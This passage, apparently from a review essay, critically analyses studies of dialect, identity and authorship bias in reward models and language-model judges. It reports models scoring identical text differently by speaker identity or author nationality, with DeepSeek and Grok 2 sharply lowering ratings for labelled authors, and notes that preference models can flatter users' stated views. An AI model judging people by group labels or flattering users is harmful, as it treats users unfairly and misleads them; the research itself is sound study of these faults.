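The example also shows how accuracy can fall without any failure to understand AAE. The rules change only words, so a reward model that lowers its score for each respelling would penalize a wordy reply but not a bare number. The paper prints eight cases in which a model switched to the wrong reply, and in four of them the rejected reply was a number or a stock refusal that the rules changed by one word at most. In the iPhone PIN case, the model scored "1234" higher than a three-sentence refusal full of dialect features. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. Translating only the prompts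 and leaving both replies in SAE would separate misunderstanding from a penalty on style, but Mire and colleagues don't report accuracy for that condition.

In a test of the penalty on style, all 17 models scored SAE texts higher than their AAE translations, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. It is unclear from the description of the test whether the prompt changed dialect along with the reply. It probably did, since for every model the effect is at least as large as in two further tests that kept the prompt fixed. If so, part of the gap could come from a prompt-level offset, the arbitrary amount that a reward model can add to the scores of all replies to one prompt.

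The fixed-prompt tests avoid this problem. All 17 models scored the SAE reply above the AAE reply, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85 when the prompt was in AAE and from 0.39 to 0.96 when it was in SAE. For 13 of the models, the preference for SAE was a little weaker when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE prompts in SAE.

### The human-written pairs

The results look very different on text that people wrote. Mire and colleagues combined two existing collections into 2,365 pairs. Of these, 2,019 are AAE tweets with SAE translations by people, the same pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used. The rest come from online sources and transcribed speech. None of these texts answers a prompt, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty one.

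Six models scored the SAE versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The table gives d for some of the models, and a positive value means the SAE versions scored higher.

| Reward model | Software-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 0.87 | -0.26 |
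| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 0.48 | -0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.47 | -0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The model with the largest penalty on translated AAE had almost none on the human-written pairs. SOLAR had the largest effect in either direction on those pairs, and it favours AAE. The three strongest reversals all come from DPO chatbots, so the way the score is computed may matter too. The offset problem doesn't affect these results, because every text had the same empty prompt.

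Mire and colleagues also correlated each model's scores with an estimate of how AAE-like each text was. On the human-written data, nine of the 17 correlations were negative. They read this as partial support for the results on translated text. The correlations are weaker evidence than the paired comparison because they compare texts with different content. For example, the larger InternLM2 model has a negative correlation (-0.19) even though it scored the AAE version of the same text very slightly higher on average.

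These are largely the same tweets for which language models produced such hostile descriptions of the speaker. Judging a person from a text and scoring the text itself are evidently different tasks, and a model can show prejudice in the first without showing it in the second. A study of stereotypes therefore can't establish whether a reward model is safe to train on, or vice versa.

### Why the two datasets disagree

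Poor translation may explain the lower scores for AAE. Alongside real features of AAE, the translated replies contain "infermation", "eat otha" for "each other" and "I'd am happy", which look like software errors. A reward model should mark down garbled text. Kim and colleagues used random typos to control for this in their audit of image-generator filters, but Mire and colleagues did not.

Their own measurements add to the suspicion. They ran both datasets through the dialect estimator used in the 2019 Twitter studies. Translation raised the average AAE probability of the chosen replies only from 0.06 to 0.10. In the human-written pairs, the average was 0.19 for the SAE versions and 0.39 for the AAE versions. The translated dataset therefore had the weaker dialect signal but produced by far the larger penalty, the reverse of what we would expect if the reward models simply penalized AAE.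 But the estimator was trained on tweets and may well miss AAE in long, formal replies.

The direction of translation is also a confound. Software translated SAE replies into AAE, while people translated AAE tweets into SAE, and in both datasets the original text scored higher more often than the translation. Rewriting tends to make text slightly less natural, whether software or a person does it, so some of the apparent dialect preference could be a preference for original text.

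Mire and colleagues prefer to blame the human-written data. Reward models learn from prompts paired with replies, and nobody knows how an empty prompt affects their scores. Tweets are also very different from the text that chatbots write. These are fair reasons to doubt that the tweet results show how a reward model will treat a chatbot's answers. But they don't explain why nine models would favour AAE, and they don't address the translation errors.

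The difference in genre might reconcile the results. A reward model could have learned that an assistant's reply should be formal but a tweet needn't be. It would then penalise AAE in answers about identity theft or blood tests but not in tweets. If so, it should also penalise slangy SAE answers, but none of these studies scored any.

My reading of all this would be too strong if it dismissed the translated data altogether.

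All 17 models penalised assistant replies that contained AAE grammar, phonetic respelling and errors, and that penalty would affect a chatbot in training. But the data don't establish a general penalty on AAE, and the tweets are decent evidence against one. To settle the question, researchers would need AAE speakers to write replies to ordinary prompts, then compare those replies' scores with those of both formal and casual SAE versions. Mire and colleagues call for human-written pairs of this kind.

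Reward models are plausibly trained on too little AAE. Mire and colleagues sampled the public preference datasets behind 13 of the models and found an average AAE probability between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for the untranslated replies in RewardBench.

### The same answer under two prompts

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for dialect gaps at every stage of building a language model, including the reward model. The study covers ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The test material was ReDial, a set of reasoning problems with parallel versions in SAE and AAE. Yang gave each reward model a problem $x_i$ together with its correct answer $y_i$, and changed only the dialect of the problem:

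$$\Delta r_i = r(x_i^{\text{SAE}}, y_i) - r(x_i^{\text{AAE}}, y_i)$$

If the scores depended only on meaning, the average gap would be zero. It differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten models, five of which gave higher scores with the SAE problem and three with the AAE problem. Averaged over the models, scores were higher with the SAE version for algorithm problems (a gap of 0.43) and with the AAE version for logic (-0.08) and planning (-0.14). The gap for maths was too small to distinguish from zero.

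Yang describes the effects as small, with d at most 0.25. That figure was calculated by task with all ten models pooled, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Dividing a single model's t-statistic by the square root of its number of pairs (1,200) gives that model's d, which is 0.42 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

This gap isn't evidence of a preference, whatever its size, because the same answer is scored under two different prompts. If the two versions of a problem have different prompt-level offsets, the scores will differ even if the model ranks every set of answers the same way for both.

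The instability that Yang reports is also roughly what one would expect from a quantity that training does not constrain. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI differ in whether the underlying Llama model had already been instruction-tuned. The gap was 0.41 without instruction tuning and -0.19 with it. Yang takes this to mean that instruction tuning reversed the dialect penalty, but the two training runs could equally have ended up with different offsets.

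The reward models could still treat the two dialects differently in a way that matters, because a problem's dialect could change how far the correct answer scores above a wrong one. Yang had already put the problems into multiple-choice form, so wrong answers are available. Subtracting a wrong answer's score from the correct answer's score under each version of the prompt would cancel the offset and show whether the margin shrinks in AAE.

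A second experiment in *The Dialect Tax* does keep the prompt fixed. Yang asked each reward model, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored single words and word fragments as replies. Some, such as "wanna" and "lil", occurred only in the dialect versions of the texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the SAE versions. Nine of the ten models scored the AAE words higher than the SAE words, and the average d was 0.24 in favour of AAE. The average was larger for Chicano English (0.44) and Singaporean English (0.40), but there was almost no difference for Indian English.

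The choice of words might explain this result, though the offset can't. This isn't a paired test, because "lil" and "Calculate" don't mean the same thing. "Calculate" is a strange answer to what the greatest thing ever is, as many SAE-only words from a set of maths and programming problems will be. The experiment is evidence against the idea that reward models lower the score for every dialect word, but it provides little evidence about whether they score AAE higher.

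The table sorts the findings of both papers by what stays the same within each comparison.

| Finding | Source | Held fixed | Unaffected by an offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by 4 points on translated AAE | Mire and colleagues | Prompt | Yes |
| Translated AAE texts score lower | Mire and colleagues | Content, but probably not the prompt's dialect | No, if the prompt changed |
| SAE replies score higher, even to AAE prompts | Mire and colleagues | Prompt | Yes |
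| Mixed preferences on human-written pairs | Mire and colleagues | Empty prompt | Yes |
| The same answer scores differently after SAE and AAE problems | Yang | Answer | No |
| Isolated dialect words score higher | Yang | Prompt | Yes |

Surviving the offset only means that a result reflects the replies. The accuracy and reply-dialect results still rest on the translation software.

Yang's study also bears on whether AAE is just noisy input to these systems. Across nine base models, average prediction loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAE problems, so a typical token was about 1.75 times less probable. When language models solved the problems, switching to AAE lowered their accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, more than character noise or translation into other languages, which lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yang didn't run the same comparison on the reward models, where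 it would be most useful.

### Whether AAE speakers want replies in AAE

Calling the preference for SAE replies a bias assumes that people who write in AAE prefer replies in AAE, but Mire and colleagues say the right behaviour is an open question for AAE speakers to decide. They cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot below an SAE one.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy African American English (AAE). Twelve university students who regularly use AAE rated the Standard American English version best on every characteristic, with large leads on trustworthiness and on suiting the chatbot's role. Heavy AAE did worst. It differed from the lighter versions mainly in having far more phonetic respelling, which Finch and colleagues think came across as exaggerated and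 offensive.

In the spoken version of the experiment, an African American voice reading SAE text did better than a standard American voice reading the same text. With light AAE added, the African American voice still beat that baseline on warmth and similarity to the listener. The raters apparently didn't object to a chatbot that sounded like them, though they did object to the dialect in writing. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only eight raters, all from one university.

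*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for text in a much larger experiment. It recruited 498 Black Americans who use AAE and had them answer hard questions about short videos. An assistant offered suggestions, in AAE for one video and in SAE for the other, and participants chose whether to accept them. The analysis covers the roughly 400 who recognised the AAE as AAE. They accepted slightly more suggestions from the SAE assistant (d = 0.12), trusted it more (0.19) and found it more satisfying (0.20). They preferred SAE more strongly when asked to choose between the two (0.44).

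Some participants enjoyed the AAE assistant, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". Others found it fake or mocking, or disliked the idea that a programmer who wasn't Black might have written it. Some called AAE improper English, so the preference for SAE may partly reflect the stigma AAE speakers face. That makes the average rating weaker evidence of what a chatbot should do.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety they would want from AI in situations such as customer service, email and text messages. The options included always SAE, always AAE, automatic detection and a switch that the user controls. Respondents mostly wanted SAE in formal settings and were more open to AAE in casual ones, and many wanted to choose for themselves. Automatic detection, which amounts to mirroring, was more acceptable for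 text messages than in other situations.

Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate AAE that language models had written after seeing real examples. On average, the raters found it at least as authentic as transcribed speech and mostly didn't find it mocking. The main exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, where they leaned very slightly towards "mocking". Clumsy AAE therefore can't fully explain why people in the other studies preferred SAE.

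If a change of verdict is warranted when informed readers make it too, a reward model's default preference for SAE replies is fairly well justified. The replies that Mire and colleagues tested also used a lot of phonetic respelling, the feature that students in Finch's study liked least. AAE speakers would quite possibly have marked down "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" too. It is unknown whether they would have done so as strongly as the reward models did, because the human and model effects come from different texts and tasks.

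AAE speakers can want answers in SAE and still want to be understood when they write in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which AAE speakers say it is frustrating to switch to standard English so that a machine will understand them. If the fall in accuracy holds up on text that people wrote, it would be a fault whatever users think about mirroring, because nobody in the preference studies asked for less accurate answers when writing in their own dialect.

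A default to SAE also has to be dropped when the user asks for another dialect. For example, someone might want help writing a text message to a cousin in the English the two of them use. A reward model that still scored the SAE draft higher would be getting the task wrong. None of these reward model tests includes such a request.

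## Reward models told who is speaking

Some experiments state the speaker's identity directly, with a sentence such as "I am a woman", instead of hinting at it through dialect. The rest of the text can stay the same, so these experiments need no translation software. If the sentence is in the response, it describes who is answering, and a change in score affects how that response compares with others. If it is in the prompt, it describes the person asking, and a change in score may only be an offset shared by every response to that prompt.

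### Identical answers from different speakers

Kumar and colleagues put the identity statement in the response. They tested the prefixes "I am a woman.", "I am a man.", "I am black.", "I am white." and "I am hispanic." They trained their own reward models on human preference data. Each model receives two candidate answers together, in a template with a question about which is better. They run each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first answer.

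Let $M(q, a_1, a_2)$ be 1 if the model prefers answer $a_1$ to answer $a_2$ for question $q$, and 0 if it doesn't. To measure the pull of a prefix, the researchers put the same answer $a$ on both sides and vary only the prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$. The win-rate deviation is the share of comparisons that $p_1$ wins, minus one half:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M\big(q_i, [p_1 a_i], [p_2 a_i]\big) - \frac{1}{2}$$

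Here $N$ is the number of question-answer pairs, and $[p\,a]$ stands for answer $a$ with prefix $p$ in front. A value of 0 means neither prefix has an advantage, and 0.5 means $p_1$ always wins.

The accuracy deviation uses two different answers, with $p_1$ on the one that people preferred ($a^{+}$) and $p_2$ on the other ($a^{-}$). It compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy when neither answer has a prefix:

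$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( M\big(q_i, [p_1 a_i^{+}], [p_2 a_i^{-}]\big) - M\big(q_i, a_i^{+}, a_i^{-}\big) \Big)$$

A prefix can have a large win-rate deviation but a small accuracy deviation. If a reward model added a tiny fixed bonus to any answer with the prefix, that answer would win every comparison with an identical answer without it, giving a win-rate deviation of 0.5. But the bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in content, so accuracy would hardly change. The accuracy deviation is therefore the better guide to whether a prefix would matter in practice.

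The main case study is a Llama 2 7B model trained on r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where upvotes show which of two comments readers preferred. Without prefixes describing the speaker, the model ranked comments as readers did 79% of the time. When two answers differed only in their prefix, it scored the "woman" version above the one with no prefix in 98.8% of cases and above the "man" version in 90.5%. The table shows its accuracy with prefixes when the answers themselves differed.

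| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | -18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | -9.2 |
| None | "I am a man." | -3.7 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | -0.1 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |

In the worst case, accuracy fell to about 61%. So for at least 18% of the pairs, a four-word prefix was enough to make the model choose the comment that readers had not preferred. Accuracy barely changed when both answers had the prefix, so it seems to raise an answer's score rather than confuse the model.

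The race prefixes had similar effects. "I am black." beat the unmarked version in 99.4% of cases and "I am white." in 79.4%. Adding "I am black." to only the worse answer lowered accuracy by 15.2 points. On a human resources forum, putting "man" on the better answer and "woman" on the worse one reduced a Llama 2 7B model's accuracy to 47.1%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Much of the advantage over unmarked answers may have little to do with gender or race. "I am a man." also beat the unmarked version, in 93.0% of cases, so the model may score comments higher when they open with something personal. Every prefix in the study states an identity. A control such as "I am a teacher." would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the personal opening. The comparison between "woman" and "man" doesn't have this problem, and its 90.5% result is still extreme.

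### Where the preference comes from

Kumar and colleagues trained seven base models on the r/legaladvice data and found a strong effect in all of them. The win-rate deviation for gender averaged between 0.36 and 0.48 in size, close to the maximum of 0.5.

They also tested which of two answers the base models preferred before any preference training. The preferences differed between models. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After the models were trained on data from four Reddit forums, their preferences converged, and they generally preferred "woman" to "man" and "black" to the other race prefixes, though the race results were less consistent.

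Models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people chose between replies written by an AI system, instead gave the highest scores to answers with no prefix. The order of the race prefixes also roughly reversed, with "white" ahead of "hispanic" and "black" last, although these results were noisy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes largely from the preference data, not the base model.

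That seems right for these prefixes, but it's less clear that the community is responsible, because the two sources differ in who wrote the answers as well as who judged them. "I am a woman." is ordinary in a Reddit comment but bizarre coming from an AI system, and Kumar and colleagues use this to explain the preference for unmarked answers in the Anthropic data. The gender preference also didn't reverse, since "woman" did at least as well as "man" on both sources. The race results are better evidence that different labellers produce different biases. The paper doesn't report whether Reddit comments that open this way earned more upvotes, which would be a more direct check.

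*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, cites some independent evidence that preferences differ between communities. In an analysis of preference datasets, Reddit users favoured informal answers, while participants in PRISM, a project that recorded people's ratings alongside their backgrounds and values, disliked them. A reward model trained on one group's preferences would presumably mark down the style the other prefers.

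The base model can also matter. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Like Yang, they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, along with similar questions, and had the models score possible answers. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The differences had a Cohen's d of about 0.4. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings.

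These findings are compatible if preference data overrides the base model only where the data contains a strong pattern. Reddit votes might well contain a strong pattern for personal openings, but few labellers have to choose between love and freedom. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Random prefixes as a remedy

As a simple fix, Kumar and colleagues propose making three extra copies of each training example, each with a randomly chosen pair of prefixes and the original label. The prefix then carries no information about which answer people preferred, so a model that relies on it makes more training errors.

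The training worked well on Llama 2 7B. Prefixes then affected accuracy much less, and no identity prefix had a clear advantage over another. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely fell. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did.

A marked preference for answers with no prefix remained. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise irrelevant text. The result is odd if the empty prefix was among those randomly assigned, as their tables suggest, because then nothing in the extra data favoured it. The preference is probably harmless in a chatbot, since most readers would also find "I am a woman." a pointless way to begin a legal answer. It would be less welcome in a system that ranks people's comments, where it would favour people who don't mention who they are.

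The method also assumes that a prefix never changes which answer people prefer. This assumption is reasonable for a question about tenancy law, but if someone asks how women recovered from a particular operation, "I am a woman." is a good reason to prefer one comment to another. Random labels would train the model to ignore it.

### How artificial is the prefix?

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes don't reflect how people normally write or how companies collect preference data. They defend the prefixes as a way to isolate the model's reaction, and point out that similar information can reach a deployed system through earlier messages, system prompts or user profiles.

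But those routes put the information in the prompt, where it applies to every candidate answer. The experiment puts different identities on competing answers, which rarely happens when a company trains a chatbot. The nearest everyday equivalent is an author's name above a text, which researchers have mostly tested on language-model judges. The result could still matter in training if a chatbot happened to start a reply with "I am a woman." and the reward model gave the reply a much higher score for it, because training would then reinforce the habit.

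The pairwise template also departs from common practice, since most reward models score one answer at a time. A small difference between two otherwise identical texts may stand out more when the model reads them together. Kumar and colleagues say their models can score single answers if one slot is left empty, but the reported results come from pairs.

### When the prompt describes the user

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, put information about the speaker in the prompt. They built a dataset called Chameleon from 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each from a different forum. They used GPT-4o to help turn each post into a psychological profile, then used clustering to find six typical profiles, including an anxious "distressed-vulnerable" user and an ambitious "driven-assertive" one.

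In the reward model test, GPT-4o answered 127 questions about public opinion and everyday dilemmas without seeing any profile. Three reward models then each scored every answer seven times, once with no profile and once with each of the six profiles on a card placed before the question. The card listed personality scores, values, attitudes to risk and advice on how to communicate with the user. The table gives Cohen's d relative to the condition without a card.

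| User profile | ArmoRM | Skywork | DeBERTa-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed-vulnerable | +0.76 | -1.12 | -1.08 |
| Self-actualised | +0.77 | -1.09 | -0.91 |
| Nonconformist-sceptical | +0.71 | -1.07 | -0.89 |
| Risk-seeking-detached | +0.61 | -1.12 | -1.16 |
| Supportive-conventional | +0.58 | -1.02 | -0.90 |
| Driven-assertive | +0.31 | -1.02 | -1.11 |

Harry and colleagues stress the first row, where ArmoRM scored the same answers higher for the distressed user and the other two models scored them lower. The researchers warn that a chatbot trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

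The other rows make this reading doubtful. ArmoRM's scores rose for every profile and the other two models' scores fell for every profile, so most of the effect seems to come from having a card at all. Skywork's scores for the distressed and the driven user differ by only 0.10. ArmoRM's differ by 0.45, but it scored answers for the self-actualised user as high as those for the distressed one. A card of similar length with no psychological content would have helped to separate the effect of having a card from the effect of its psychological content.

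The warning about training also doesn't follow. A chatbot can't choose who writes to it, and if a reward model shifts the scores of all replies to a given person by the same amount, the same reply still scores best. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so we can't tell from their data whether any ranking changed.

They require that an answer $y$ get the same score whichever user, $a$ or $b$, the prompt $x$ describes:

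$$r(x_a, y) = r(x_b, y)$$

An offset alone would break this rule without doing any harm. A fairer version of the rule would require equal margins between two answers:

$$r(x_a, y_1) - r(x_a, y_2) = r(x_b, y_1) - r(x_b, y_2)$$

Any offset cancels here, so a violation means that the description of the user changed how the answers compare.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the second rule in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the person is Black or white, or female or male, and kept those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A newer Skywork reward model then scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. The analysis used only answers without words like "she" or "Black", so the answer's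 text was identical both times.

On average, an answer scored 0.24 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, and 0.24 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The gains varied with the prompt the answer was written for, so they were not purely a constant offset. Answers written for the white prompt gained 0.33 under it, while answers written for the Black prompt gained 0.15. Under the male prompt, answers written for a man gained 0.38 and answers written for a woman gained 0.09.

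So most of the average shift is a harmless offset, but changing the race in the prompt also moved the margin between the two sets of answers by 0.18 points, and changing the gender moved it by 0.29. By the sigmoid formula, these shifts turn an even choice into roughly 54 to 46 for race and 57 to 43 for gender.

That is small for a single comparison, but training involves many. Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these scores with GRPO, a method that rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. GRPO removes the offset but leaves the change in margins. According to language-model judges, the trained model treated the groups less evenly than before, with more stereotypes, differences in tone and unrequested remarks about identity.

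### Should the score depend on the user?

Harry and colleagues think the user should not affect how a response is judged. They compare a chatbot to a teacher, who should adapt to each student but shouldn't be rated lower for having struggling students.

The analogy is a good argument against letting a card raise or lower every score. It doesn't support giving each answer the same score for every user, because someone grading a teacher would want to know which student the lesson was for. Harry and colleagues also want chatbots to reassure anxious users and get straight to the point with confident ones. If each answer had the same score for both users, training would push the chatbot to give them the same top-scoring answer. The researchers designed their 50 dilemmas so that the appropriate response "genuinely depends on user psychology", so a competent judge should change its ranking to suit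 the user. Equal scores make more sense for qualities such as factual accuracy, which don't depend on who is asking.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. A reward model that can't tell users apart can favour A, which always disappoints 49%, or alternate between the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

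Barreto and colleagues describe the choice as a game. Let $z(h)$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers A. A player who chooses before learning who the user is can expect to satisfy at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[z], 1 - \mathbb{E}[z])$ of users, which is 51% when preferences split 51-49. A player who chooses afterwards can expect to satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\max(z, 1 - z)]$, which is never lower. If every user has a firm preference, this is 100%. But the same split could arise if every user were nearly indifferent, with $z(h) = 0.51$ for all of them, and then knowing the user wouldn't help. The case for personalisation therefore depends on how firmly people disagree, which a vote count doesn't show. Barreto and colleagues accept that when users agree, a personalised model may need more data just to match a non-personalised one.

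Their own model gives user $h$ the reward

$$r_h(x, y) = \phi(x, y) \cdot w_h$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the answer, learned from many raters, and $w_h$ records how much this user likes or dislikes each one. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the model estimates only the weights, using a few pairs that the user has ranked. With ten such pairs, it predicted the choices of 500 new users about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two older chatbots given ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

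The users were artificial, though. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as length and the number of adverbs, and real people's tastes are surely messier. Another test used existing reward models as the users, and the method matched or beat a model without personalisation in most cases. This test is closer to human preferences, but each reward model reflects the average preferences of a group rather than those of one person.

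*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to real users' questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one following a list of what the particular user wanted to know and the other avoiding it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, though the ones that avoided the list scored somewhat lower on helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0). The two kinds differed much more in how well they met the user's criteria.

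Without any information about the user, the best model reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues call this a struggle, but a judge that knows nothing about the user has little basis for guessing which of two decent answers that person wants. A more informative result is that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the user's actual criteria. This was a fairly easy test, because the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid those criteria. The users themselves also didn't choose between the answers. Still, the result shows that a judge can use information about a user when it is explicit and relevant.

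When Ma and colleagues pasted a user's past questions into the prompts of standard reward models, accuracy fell. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the questions must have changed rankings, mostly for the worse, and not just shifted all the scores equally. That makes it more plausible that Chameleon's cards would change rankings too, though a list of old questions isn't a personality profile. When a separate model first turned the history into the user's likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original. Training reward models with user profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but often hurt with a smaller one.

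A preference model fitted to one person's choices could learn to flatter that person very efficiently. Demir and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preference models favour answers that match a user's stated views. A fixed profile may also go out of date quickly. In the Chameleon data, only about 27% of the variation in profiles was between people. The rest, which includes measurement error, was between posts by the same person.

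Adjusting scores to a user's own choices is much easier to defend than adjusting them to a group label, since two women may want opposite things from an answer. Barreto's model learns from the user's choices and doesn't require their race or gender. A reward model that reacts to "I am a woman." has only the label, so it has to rely on whatever it has learned about women as a group.

Demir and colleagues take a middle position, deciding prompt by prompt whether race or gender should affect the answer. They sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into 1,737 where it shouldn't, 379 where it should, such as a request for notable female filmmakers, and 466 where either approach is acceptable, such as advice before a blind date. When they trained a chatbot to treat groups alike only on the first kind, it still used race and gender properly where they mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy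 written with domain experts, but Demir and colleagues describe the judgements behind the labels as contestable. They plan to release the prompts but not the scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their own answers as the correct ones.

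## Language-model judges told who wrote the text

An operator who asks a language model to grade an essay or review a paper can pass on the author's name, employer or nationality, often without meaning to. Unlike the identity statements in the reward model experiments, these labels usually appear outside the text, in the judge's instructions or in a file name. A fixed deduction for one group of authors does harm here because an editor compares papers by different authors, and the deduction lowers that whole group in the ranking.

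### "A person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. They used four models: the January 2025 versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner (R1), and the late-2024 versions of xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from mask rules to the war in Gaza, in reply to a prompt asking for "the right position to hold". Each model then rated all 4,800 statements ten times, with a different attribution each time, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One version gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

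The judges rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 1, given here as percentages. When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. This is not very surprising, because the judges were rating the sort of position they produce themselves when asked for the right one. Because these ratings were already so high, source labels could lower them far more than raise them.

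Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average agreement by 6.18 points, the largest drop among the four models. On international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral and 2.64 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop wasn't statistically significant.

Some individual ratings collapsed completely:

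| Judge | What the statement supports | By "a person" | With a country added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Taiwan's independence | 85% | 0% (China) |
| DeepSeek | Ukraine against Russia | 95% | 15% (China) |
| DeepSeek | Media free of state influence | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Grok 2 | Universal public healthcare | 95% | 0% (US) |

Germani and Spitale picked these cases as illustrations. If ratings for 29% of the political statements fell from 85% to 0% and the rest didn't change, DeepSeek's average would drop by about as much as it did, so large drops on a minority of statements could account for the whole effect. Each judge rated each statement only once per label, so randomness could explain part of the change in any single case, but it could hardly explain the average change over 600 statements.

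### Prejudice, authenticity or the wrong question

DeepSeek's explanation for its rating of the Taiwan statement changed along with the rating. It was mostly about the argument's coherence when the label was neutral, but with the Chinese label it was based on the expectation that someone from China would accept the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's explanation for the healthcare statement changed in a similar way, citing a mismatch with how American healthcare works.

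Germani and Spitale conclude that this is a "procedural shortcut" rather than xenophobia. On their account, the model rates the statement from the position of the author's government, as if people shared their government's views. The results by topic mostly fit this explanation. The Chinese label brought no visible penalty on environmental topics, and on Gaza DeepSeek's agreement was 1.17 points higher with the Chinese label than with no label, whereas a general dislike of Chinese authors should lower ratings on every topic. On healthcare, the American label lowered ratings instead.

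A second possibility is that developers trained some models to follow an official line on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's reasoning showed a conflict between assessing the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's position. The rating for another pro-independence statement also fell from 50% to 0% when the label named DeepSeek as the author. But Grok 2 is an American model and its ratings fell too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

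The experiment can't fully separate prejudice against Chinese authors from a judgement about authenticity, because it has too few statements that support Beijing's position. The missing test is to add the Chinese label to such statements. Prejudice would lower their ratings too, whereas an expectation about what Chinese people believe would leave the ratings unchanged or raise them.

Even if the authenticity account is right, I don't think it justifies the judges' scores. It means the judges treated an individual as a spokesperson for a state, which penalizes people who disagree with their government. A Chinese dissident's essay would get a zero, while the same essay from an unnamed person would not.

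The wording of the task probably increased the effect of naming an author. "Rate your agreement" doesn't specify whose standpoint to use, so a judge could end up rating how well the statement fits its stated author. Being from China is relevant to whether someone is likely to have written the text, but not to whether Taiwan should be independent, which is what the statement was about. A version of the experiment that asked separately about agreement, quality of argument and likely authorship would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

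### Human and machine labels

The same experiment found a very small preference for human authors over machines. Compared with no label, labeling the author as "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. The University of Zurich's own article, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, quotes Spitale as seeing "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong claim to base on differences of less than one point in a hundred.

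Labels matter more when the judge has to choose between two texts. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of them. A sentence after each pair said that one text was by a human author and the other by a language model, for example, and then the researchers swapped the labels. Their measure is the change in how often the judge picks the first text:

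$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{human, LLM}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{LLM, human})$$

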